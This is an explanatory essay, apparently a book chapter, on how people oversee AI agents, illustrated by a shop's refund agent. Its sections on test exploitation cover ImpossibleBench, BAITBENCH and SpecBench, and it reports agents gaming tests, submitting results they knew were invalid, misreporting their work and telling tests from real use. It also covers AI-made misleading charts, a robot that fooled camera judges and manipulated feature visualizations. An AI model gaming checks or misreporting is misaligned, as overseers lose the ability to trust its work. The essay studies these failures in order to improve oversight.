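These tests examine the payment software. To test the agent that decides on refunds, the shop could run it in a simulation with invented orders, no real money, and a language model playing the customers. One customer might complain angrily, and another might falsely claim that a staff member had promised a refund. A program would then check the ledger.

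The results apply to the real shop only if the simulated customers behave like real ones. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared actual users of programming tools with a language model standing in for them. With one tool, the model's feedback agreed with people's about as closely as people agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.72). With another, the model agreed with people clearly less than they agreed with each other (0.64 against 0.87).

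### What a clean run shows

An agent may respond differently each time, so one successful simulation shows little. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails a randomly drawn test. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* tests without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A clean run of 300 tests puts it below 1%, and 3,000 tests put it below 0.1%. A shop that pays a million refunds a year could still get almost 1,000 of them wrong.

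The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the shop tests its software on 300 past orders chosen at random, and three of them had a second refund request. A clean run puts the overall failure rate below 1%. But for orders with a second request, *n* is 3, and the exact formula gives a bound of 63%. If the program that checks each payment separately overpays on half of such orders, it has a one in eight chance of passing all three. Its overall failure rate would be 0.5%, so the 1% bound would still be correct. Once customers discovered that a second request works, more orders would have one, and the shop would start losing money.

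The calculation also assumes that the system treats a test like any other input. If the system can recognise tests, it may fail at a different rate in use than in tests, and passing any number of tests then puts no limit on its failure rate in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude models can tell tests from real work.

Training or selecting a system against the tests invalidates the bound even if the system recognises none of them. Suppose each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing a set of tests. If an agent rewrites its code until the tests pass, trying up to 50 unrelated wrong programs, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of older automatic program-repair software, in which wrong repairs that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. They therefore distinguish tests that influenced the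 choice of program from tests that the overseer reserved for the final judgement. Only the reserved tests support the 3/*n* bound, and if the agent revises its program after failing one of them, the overseer needs new ones.

### Approving examples instead of code

Tests can also help people work out what they want. TiCoder, a research system from 2024, asks a language model for several programs and several tests, and runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. If *a* programs pass a test and *b* fail it, the test's score is

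min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*).

The user approves or rejects the test, and TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the answer.

Suppose a model writes five refund programs, two with a limit on each payment and three with a limit on the total. A test with one $60 refund scores 0, because all five programs treat it the same way. A test with a second $60 refund scores 2/3, so TiCoder would ask the manager about it. TiCoder can find an ambiguity that nobody has noticed, because it looks for cases on which the programs disagree. But if all five programs misread the policy in the same way, TiCoder won't ask about the misreading.

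Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Each completed three short tasks, and each task came with five AI-written programs, only one of them correct. Participants had to find the correct one under three conditions:

| What participants did first | Tasks answered correctly | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
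| Nothing; they saw all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| Approved or rejected two tests | 84% | 28 |
| Supplied the expected output of two tests | 64% | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% was not. The researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs, so a tool that chose its own tests might help less.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 approved it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have approved a test with the wrong answer, 3. An AI system that writes the expected answers could exploit this. Asking people for the answer prevents this, but then their own mistakes get into the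 tests, and each mistake makes TiCoder discard the correct program.

People seem to be worse at judging general rules than individual cases. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 86 participants judged rules of the kind property-based tests check. They recognised 74% of the correct rules but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a sensitivity *d*′ of about 0.6, far below the 2.3 of the refund manager who missed a quarter of the bad refunds. Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall, and incomplete ones made participants more confident than no explanation did.

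The largest difference came from a function that lists the items two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1, but the incorrect rule required two. Only 10% of participants recognised that rule as incorrect, while 92% recognised the correct rule for the same function. *Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates TiCoder with almost the same task. The user rejects a result that keeps a duplicate, which tells the system to leave duplicates out. The experiments had different participants and tasks, so they don't prove that examples are easier to judge than rules. But when ten other programmers thought aloud about such rules, they used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they called a rule incorrect. A tool that supplies the counterexample would do the hardest part of this work for them.

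Instead of judging examples, a user can check a program by reading a description of it in restricted English. Yuan and colleagues built a tool that translates code into such English, mostly by fixed rules, and asks the user about lines that may not match the request. It produced correct programs more often than TiCoder did, but most of the evidence comes from simulated users, the study with real people had only eight participants, and the researchers were evaluating their own tool. There is still good reason to expect this result for tasks where one example is hard to judge. A manager knows immediately whether a second $60 refund is right, but hardly anyone could tell from one example whether a sales forecast of 4,312 units is right. The manager could instead judge a description of how the program calculates the forecast.

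### Wrong work that passes

Most of the evidence on how often tests miss errors comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to fix real problems in open-source software. An AI system succeeds if its code passes tests taken from the project's own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that people have screened.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 solutions by 30 leading agents that had passed these tests. They had language models write plausible but wrong solutions, a form of mutation testing, to find gaps in the tests and fill them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the solutions, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one problem, the software had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so it passed 25 solutions that skipped the conversion.

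A later model did not do better on this measure. In Ma, Mikek and colleagues' *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 problems. Other models then searched for inputs on which its solutions behaved differently from the projects' own fixes. Only 58.2% of the problems had a solution that passed the tests and showed no such difference. Nearly a third of the passing solutions therefore behaved differently from the project's fix on some input, although some of these differences may be acceptable.

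Ma and colleagues also gave the model a correct specification in advance. With a specification in structured English, its solutions passed the tests on 97.8% of problems, but passed both the tests and the search for differences on only 80.0%. With a formal specification, they passed the tests on 95.1%, and both the tests and formal verification on 94.2%. The final checks differ, so 80.0% and 94.2% are not strictly comparable, but the tests alone would have made structured English look slightly better.

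The people who run a project may apply a broader standard than its tests do. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions that the projects had actually adopted. Some of the rejected solutions failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but others were rejected for their style, so the figure is not an error rate. The agents also had no chance to revise their work, and the newest model tested dated from 2025.

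Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. The company estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests fail valid solutions because they require details that the task never mentions, while others check too little. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use this benchmark in place of SWE-bench Verified.

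These audits concern new code, but an agent can also change the meaning of existing code without failing a test. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that includes 500 such changes in 100 tasks. In one, a program that should have counted exact matches counted answers with a similar meaning instead. The researchers selected changes that contradicted the documentation but passed the existing tests, so the number doesn't show how often such changes happen. In a shop that tests only single refunds, an agent could make this kind of change by replacing the limit on the total with a limit on each payment.

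Eight AI models then tried to find and explain the changes. With direct access to the code and the documentation, they scored between 0.13 and 0.69 out of 1 for their explanations. They did worse at noticing requirements missing from the documentation, scoring between 0.12 and 0.49 on another 100 tasks for which the researchers had deleted 484 conditions from the documents. Sun and colleagues raised the best scores to 0.73 and 0.56 by organising the evidence for the models. Omitted requirements are the harder problem for an overseer who relies on tests, because people usually write tests from the same document, and if the policy doesn't mention store credit, the tests probably won't either.

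### How often models exploit tests

The errors described so far could all be honest mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models break explicit instructions to pass tests. It altered tests to contradict the written task and told models to follow the task, so a model could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks and 54% of another, but only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming problems.

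Newer agents still behave this way. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that seven frontier agents exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of their runs on machine-learning tasks, and that they often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The researchers had planted the shortcuts, so the rate shows what agents do when a shortcut is available but does not show how common shortcuts are in ordinary work.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features. All the frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests. They scored lower on the hidden tests, and for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase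 in the size of the program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, in which an agent pursues the score instead of the goal. Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling this gap a measure of reward hacking. An agent could write one piece of code that limits card refunds and another that limits store credit, and fail to notice that a customer can claim $60 from each. The overseer wrongly accepts the code whether the agent made a mistake or hacked the tests, but better instructions might prevent the mistake and do little about an agent that ignores them.

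### Hidden tests and independent authors

Hiding the tests from the agent is the most direct defence. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this brought the exploitation rate close to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. When the agents could read the tests but not change them, their ordinary performance recovered, but some exploitation continued. A software team could combine the two approaches by giving the agent some tests to work with and keeping others hidden for the final decision.

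Instructions are less reliable. The strictest wording cut GPT-5's exploitation rate from 92% to 1% on the short problems, but on the SWE-bench tasks a stricter prompt cut it only from 66% to 54%. In *BAITBENCH*, telling agents to produce valid results reduced exploitation by 6.2 points. Letting agents stop and flag a task for a person worked better for some models. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This defence brings natural language back into oversight, because somebody has to read what the agent thinks is wrong with the test.

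Hidden tests don't help if they contain the same misunderstanding as the program. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI system for code. The system usually writes both, so the tests are not independent evidence. The user then has to check whether the tests express what they intended, which moves the work without reducing it. As with a specification written twice, a person who knows the shop is a better safeguard than a second model, which may misread "refund" in the same way.

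The manager can provide that independence without reading any code. An engineer lists a dozen short sequences of requests, including $60 by card followed by $60 in store credit, and the manager writes "pay" or "refuse" beside each one before seeing what the software does. The shop can rerun these cases whenever it changes the agent or the payment program. It should hide some cases from the agent and add new amounts and combinations over time, because an agent that has worked against the same dozen cases for a year may have learned little more than how to pass them.

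## Charts, diagrams and recordings

A dozen test cases show how the agent handles requests that somebody chose. To find out what it does with real customers, the manager has to look at real orders, and there may be far too many to read. A visual display makes them easier to compare by turning data into positions, lengths, colours, shapes or movements. Someone has to decide what the display leaves out, and a person can spot one unusual order among a thousand at a glance only if it shows individual orders.

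### What each dot stands for

Suppose the shop has 1,000 orders of $100. On 999 of them the agent paid a single refund of $50, and on the last it paid two refunds of $60. The mean refund per order is

(999 × $50 + $120) / 1,000 = $50.07.

The last order raises the mean from $50.00 to $50.07, a difference nobody would notice on a bar chart of the mean. A plot with one dot per order and a line at $100 makes the breach obvious, because 999 dots are at $50 and one is at $120, above the line.

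A plot with one dot per payment instead shows 999 dots at $50 and two at $60, all below the line. Whoever designed this plot treated the refund limit as a limit on each payment, perhaps without realising there was a choice. A manager who looks at the plot every morning and sees nothing above the line has accepted that reading of the policy without seeing it stated in words or symbols.

Even a chart of order totals can fail to reveal an unusual order. A histogram groups the orders by total and shows the number in each group as the height of a bar. If the bar for the 999 ordinary orders is 500 pixels tall, the bar for the order with $120 of refunds is half a pixel tall.

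Once the shop has set its rule, a program can compare every total with $100 more reliably than a person looking at dots. The plot is more useful for problems that nobody has written a rule about. A manager might notice and question a cluster of refunds at $99 or a burst of them at three in the morning, all of which a test suite would have passed.

### Accurate data, misleading charts

A chart can mislead even if every number behind it is right. Suppose the average refund rises from $50 to $52. If the vertical axis starts at $49, the second bar is three times as tall as the first. An axis that covers too wide a range can hide a difference. On a chart 500 pixels tall with an axis that runs to $10,000, the $120 order sits less than four pixels above the others.

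Researchers have long known that such design choices in charts distort people's judgements, as *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) notes in its review of the field. AI systems can now make these choices automatically. In *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) had language models redesign bar and line charts to mislead readers about a particular question. The models changed only the design, so a careful reader could still work out the right answer.

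The researchers then tested 48 people. Everyone began with 25 honest charts, on which the two halves of the group scored about the same (85% and 88%). For the next 30 questions, one half saw honest charts and answered 88.3% correctly, while the other half saw the misleading versions and answered 71.9% correctly. Truncated axes, like the one with the $49 baseline, had no significant effect, but only two of the 30 charts used one.

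An overseer who hands the charts to another AI system has the same problem. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) analysed more than 16,000 answers by models that read images and found that even advanced ones were often misled. In tests by Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues, the average accuracy of 19 models fell by 17.2 percentage points on one set of charts. Extra training raised one small model's accuracy from 42% to 52% on the kind of misleading charts it had trained on, but lowered its accuracy on honest charts from 77% to 66%. Most of these models are now a generation or more old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. A model with access to the ledger can also use that instead of the chart.

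The shop can prevent this kind of manipulation by not letting the agent draw the charts. An engineer can choose the design in advance and have separate software fill it in from the ledger. The agent could then influence the charts only through its payments. That is still a weakness if the design is poor, as with the plot of single payments.

### Checking an agent's steps

An agent's work on one task is harder to plot than a ledger, because every step is different. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check such work. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent operates a web browser for its user. Each study had only twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about AI agents.

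In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They could watch the browser live, look through screenshots, and read a trace that described every action and summarised groups of actions. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the results were wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

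The failed pizza order is a small example of what a picture can add. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and more of them preferred its visual parts than preferred its text, so the researchers made three shorter formats by hand for the second study. In that study, participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. Every format let them click through to marked screenshots and open the full trace.

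| Format | What it contains | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A paragraph with links to screenshots | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

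Participants were worst at finding errors with the most diagrammatic format and best with a checklist written in prose. This is weak evidence about the formats themselves, because each format had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, and the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Participants also spent about two minutes longer on the checklist.

The formats differed in content as well as appearance. The flowchart showed what the agent did, while the checklist showed what a correct answer needed and what the agent had assumed. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the second $60 refund would have the same effect. Its steps might be "read complaint", "look up order", "compare refund with price" and "pay", which all look sensible. A list of assumptions could include "the limit applies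 to each payment", which the manager might well question.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and this time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the combined interface, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

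With the new interface, participants took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error, instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. With so few cases, the size of this effect is very uncertain, but its direction is worrying because a confident overseer has less reason to look again.

The checklist's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. An agent that misreports its work could therefore get a column of ticks, and a manager in a hurry would probably look at those first.

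A larger experiment found a clear benefit from diagrams. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 university students to check AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Some students saw ordinary text, while others saw a graph with quantities as nodes and the operations connecting them as arrows. The graph group judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly and found the exact faulty step in 85.2% of cases, compared with 73.5% and 66.1% for the text group.

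Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The figures for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because rejecting every solution doesn't identify the step. It is less clear that the graph itself produced these results. Students who saw text with coloured variables, a summary and buttons for moving through the steps scored 80.6%, which was not significantly different from the graph group's score.

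The task may explain why the graph helped here and the flowchart apparently didn't. The graph contained everything needed to check a sum, including the numbers. A flowchart of a visit to the aquarium's website can be accurate without showing that the youth price was a guess.

### Judging recorded behaviour

People can also judge a system by watching what it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgments to train systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. These choices trained the systems through RLHF, the method that companies later applied to written answers.

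The model that predicts people's choices gives each moment of a clip a score. If the scores add up to *R*₁ for the first clip and *R*₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

If two clips have equal totals, the predicted probability that the person prefers either one is 50%. If one clip leads by 1, the probability that the person prefers it is 73%. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability is never above 95%, even when one clip is obviously better.

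For simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons between clips were enough to train on. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A formula that the researchers spent two hours writing produced a less elegant backflip. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define, and for such behaviour a recording is a better interface than a formal specification. The process still used language, since the people judging the clips first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

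The method also produced a well-known false acceptance. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on the recording. A flat image doesn't record how far away things are, so a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. Training rewarded whatever looked right to the people watching, so the robot learned this without being told to deceive anyone. Training also rewarded what looked right in the case of the persuasive but wrong answers that Wen and colleagues studied.

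OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. A second camera at the side would probably have worked too. But each fix covers only one known gap in the recording, and a robot trained against human judgement may find another.

Short clips also leave out anything that happens over a longer period. If the manager compared clips that each showed a single refund, no clip would include both $60 payments, which were a week apart. Longer recordings solve this but take much more time to watch. At one minute each, recordings of 1,000 refunds would take almost 17 hours to watch.

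When an agent uses a computer, a recording made by the browser has an important advantage over the agent's report because the agent doesn't write it. The garlic puffs and fries would have been easy to check this way. Omissions are harder to see. Most of the wrong lists of tuna recipes were wrong because the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section. A recording contains only the pages the agent opened, so the overseer has to know, or think to ask, what else was there. One participant in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. Participants also skipped some of the screenshots they had, so overseers may not look at everything in a recording even when it is complete.

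### Heatmaps of what mattered

A recording shows only an agent's outward behaviour, which may not reveal why it made a decision. Suppose the refund agent also examines customers' photographs and approves a refund for a scratched table. The manager might want to know whether the agent responded to the scratch or to something irrelevant, such as the customer's expensive kitchen. A saliency map is meant to show this by colouring the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision.

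The simplest kind uses the gradient. If *S* is the model's score for "scratched" and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the map shows

∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ,

which is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. For a toy model with two pixels and *S* = 3*x*₁ + 0*x*₂, the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0 for the second, so only the first lights up. If training had produced the weights 0 and 3 instead, only the second would light up. A map that explains what a model has learned should therefore change when the weights change.

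Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps in two ways. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, and they trained models on images with shuffled labels. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed. The maps from the failed methods hardly changed even when the model's weights were random, and they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a model. Maps from some other methods changed numerically but still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, so a person judging by eye could easily have mistaken a map from a random network for a real explanation.

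The test results depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used specially designed tasks with several objects in each picture, and guided backpropagation passed. A failure in the original tests therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless everywhere, but it does mean that a plausible-looking map is poor evidence, and later work supports this.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell dogs from cats. In one set of images, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. In a second set it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Given a random dog and a random cat from similar images, they ranked the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time, compared with 79% when the watermark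 was equally common on both animals.

The researchers then made saliency maps with five popular methods. All five highlighted the watermark for every network, including those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. A manager who saw the watermark highlighted would have learned that it was conspicuous, but little about whether the network relied on it. The fall from 92% to 79% in an ordinary test was much better evidence of reliance. Plain gradients and GradCAM were not among the five methods, so this result doesn't count against them.

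Interpretability research on language models has a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined a common tool that splits a model's activations into separate features, which software then describes and scores. In many settings, features from models with random weights scored similarly to features from trained models.

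### Do heatmaps help people?

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 studies of people who used saliency maps. The maps more often made no difference to performance than improved it, and they sometimes made it worse. People tended to take a map as a sign that the AI was right, and so agreed with predictions that were wrong or uncertain.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% working alone, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction therefore added 5.2 percentage points and the map another 0.8. When the explanation led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were incorrect.

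*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. With GradCAM heatmaps, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster. However, they always assessed the scans without the heatmaps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same scans a second time.

### Pictures of what a unit detects

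A saliency map concerns one decision, while a feature visualization is a picture of what a single unit inside a network responds to in general. To make one, software starts with an image of random noise and keeps adjusting it so that the unit responds more strongly. For a unit that detects feathers, the result may be a strange but recognisable pattern of feathers.

Feature visualizations carry some information about what activates a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people used them to predict which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly, and did well above chance. They did even better with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder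 task, in which people predicted which of two patches would change the unit's response more if covered. They found no evidence that feature visualizations helped more than simpler pictures did. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found no improvement in how well people could interpret single units as networks or their training data grew.

Someone who controls the network can also decide what the pictures show. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this with a small circuit of six units. One unit can distinguish natural images from the artificial kind that a visualization produces with more than 99% accuracy. The circuit passes on the signal from a feather detector for natural images and from a doughnut detector for artificial ones. An inspector who visualizes the circuit's output therefore sees a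 doughnut, although in normal use it responds to feathers. A small change can make the visualization show the Mona Lisa instead. The researchers manipulated every unit in the final layer, and the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This is the visual equivalent of an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. It requires access to the network's design, so a company with something to hide from a regulator is more likely to do it than a model acting on its own. But Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks that nobody had tampered with, and found that they process feature visualizations along largely different paths from those they use for natural images. They also proved that no one can guarantee the method is reliable for a network they know nothing about.

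An inspector who also looked at photographs would have noticed that the doughnut was false, because the photographs that activated the unit most strongly would still have been of feathers.

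## Argument maps and safety cases

Even an accurate photograph, ledger entry or test result can leave the overseer to work out what it proves. An argument map shows that reasoning as a diagram, with the claim at the top, reasons and evidence underneath, and objections attached to whatever they dispute. Unlike a flowchart of an agent's actions, which shows the order of events, it shows why a conclusion is supposed to follow.

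The refund agent could defend its two payments of $60 on a $100 order with a map like this, to which the manager has added an objection:

- Claim: the two refunds complied with the policy.
  - Support: each payment was at most the amount paid.
    - Evidence: the ledger lists two refunds of $60 on a $100 order.
  - Support: the policy limits each payment and not the total.
    - Evidence: the policy says "no refund", in the singular.
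    - Objection: the limit applies to the whole order.
      - Evidence: the manager's written answer to an earlier question.

The objection defeats the sub-claim that the policy limits only single payments. The ledger is still right, and each payment was under $100, but the top claim needed both supporting reasons, so it fails too. If the reasons had been independent, either could have supported the claim alone. A good map therefore has to show which reasons depend on each other, because a paragraph of prose can easily obscure this.

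### Goal Structuring Notation

The most developed use of such diagrams is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and car makers, hospitals and others later adopted them. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes its six main elements, which could look like this for the shop:

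| Element | Purpose | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to establish | The agent never refunds more than the customer paid |
| Strategy | The way a goal divides into smaller goals | Argue separately about card refunds and store credit |
| Solution | Evidence for a goal | A machine-checked proof about the card program; test results for store credit |
| Context | How to interpret a goal or strategy | "Refund" means everything the shop returns on an order |
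| Assumption | Something that has to be true for the argument to work | No other program can issue refunds |
| Justification | Why a step is acceptable | The two programs share no code, so each needs its own evidence |

A safety case can thus combine the other interfaces. A proof or test result becomes one box in the diagram, and the boxes above it show why it matters. The context box defines "refund", but in an English sentence.

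Safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have attracted wide interest since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates. Some of this work uses a similar notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable patterns for this notation.

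Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Engineers build an aircraft's safety case throughout its design, so the argument rests on the decisions that made the aircraft safe. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made just before release, that tests found nothing dangerous. In one published template, evidence sits directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety argument about two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

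### Computing which arguments stand

Some argument maps allow a computer to work out the verdict. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed treating arguments as points and attacks as arrows between them, and ignoring everything else about them. Take three arguments about the shop:

- *A*: the second $60 refund complied with the policy.
- *B*: the two refunds total $120, which is more than the customer paid.
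- *C*: the limit applies to each payment, so the total doesn't matter.

*C* attacks *B*, and *B* attacks *A*. For any set *S* of accepted arguments, let *F*(*S*) be the set of arguments whose every attacker has an attacker in *S*. The most cautious of the standard methods starts with nothing accepted and applies *F* until the result stops changing:

1. *F*(∅) = {*C*}, because *C* has no attackers.
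2. *F*({*C*}) = {*A*, *C*}, because *A*'s only attacker is *B*, and *C* attacks *B*.
3. *F*({*A*, *C*}) = {*A*, *C*}, so the calculation ends.

*A* and *C* stand, and *B* falls. The agent wins, although *B* is true.

We can now add a fourth argument, *D*, "the limit applies to the whole order". *C* and *D* attack each other, since the policy allows both readings. Every argument now has an attacker, so *F*(∅) is empty and the computer leaves all four undecided, which fits an ambiguous policy. If the manager rules in favour of *D*, the attack from *C* on *D* is removed, and the computer accepts *D* and *B* and rejects *A* and *C*.

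The computer applies these rules perfectly without using the text of the arguments. In the original example, *A* would still stand if *C* read "the moon is made of cheese". A person or a language model has to write each argument and, in most systems, decide which arguments attack which. Language is therefore still needed, but only for the text in the boxes and the choice of arrows.

Newer systems give arguments a strength as well. In ArgEval, which *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) introduces, a language model writes arguments for and against a decision and scores each one, and a fixed formula combines the scores. One common formula gives a claim that starts at 0.5, with support *s* and attack *a*, a final strength of

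0.5 + (*s* − *a*)/2.

With support of 0.6 and an objection scored at 0.8, the claim gets a final score of 0.4, and a system that accepts anything above 0.5 rejects it. If the model scores the same objection at 0.4, the claim gets 0.6 and passes. Users of ArgEval can change a score or add an argument, and Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, offer a similar web tool. Both tools show people exactly which number to dispute, which a paragraph of reasons does not, but this helps only if somebody disputes it. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, point out that systems of this kind compute verdicts from unchecked scores and links.

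Bąba and Chudziak also tested how well an AI reviewer checks the form of such graphs. They took human-made maps of 112 short texts and planted structural faults in copies of them, such as a missing field or a circle of claims that support each other. The reviewer caught at least 93% of each kind of fault on all three attempts. It also wrongly rejected 11 of the 112 correct maps, or about 10%. An ordinary program can find these faults in about a thousandth of a second, without missing any or rejecting correct maps. Neither the program nor the test covers the harder question of whether *C* is a good answer to *B*.

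### Does mapping improve reasoning?

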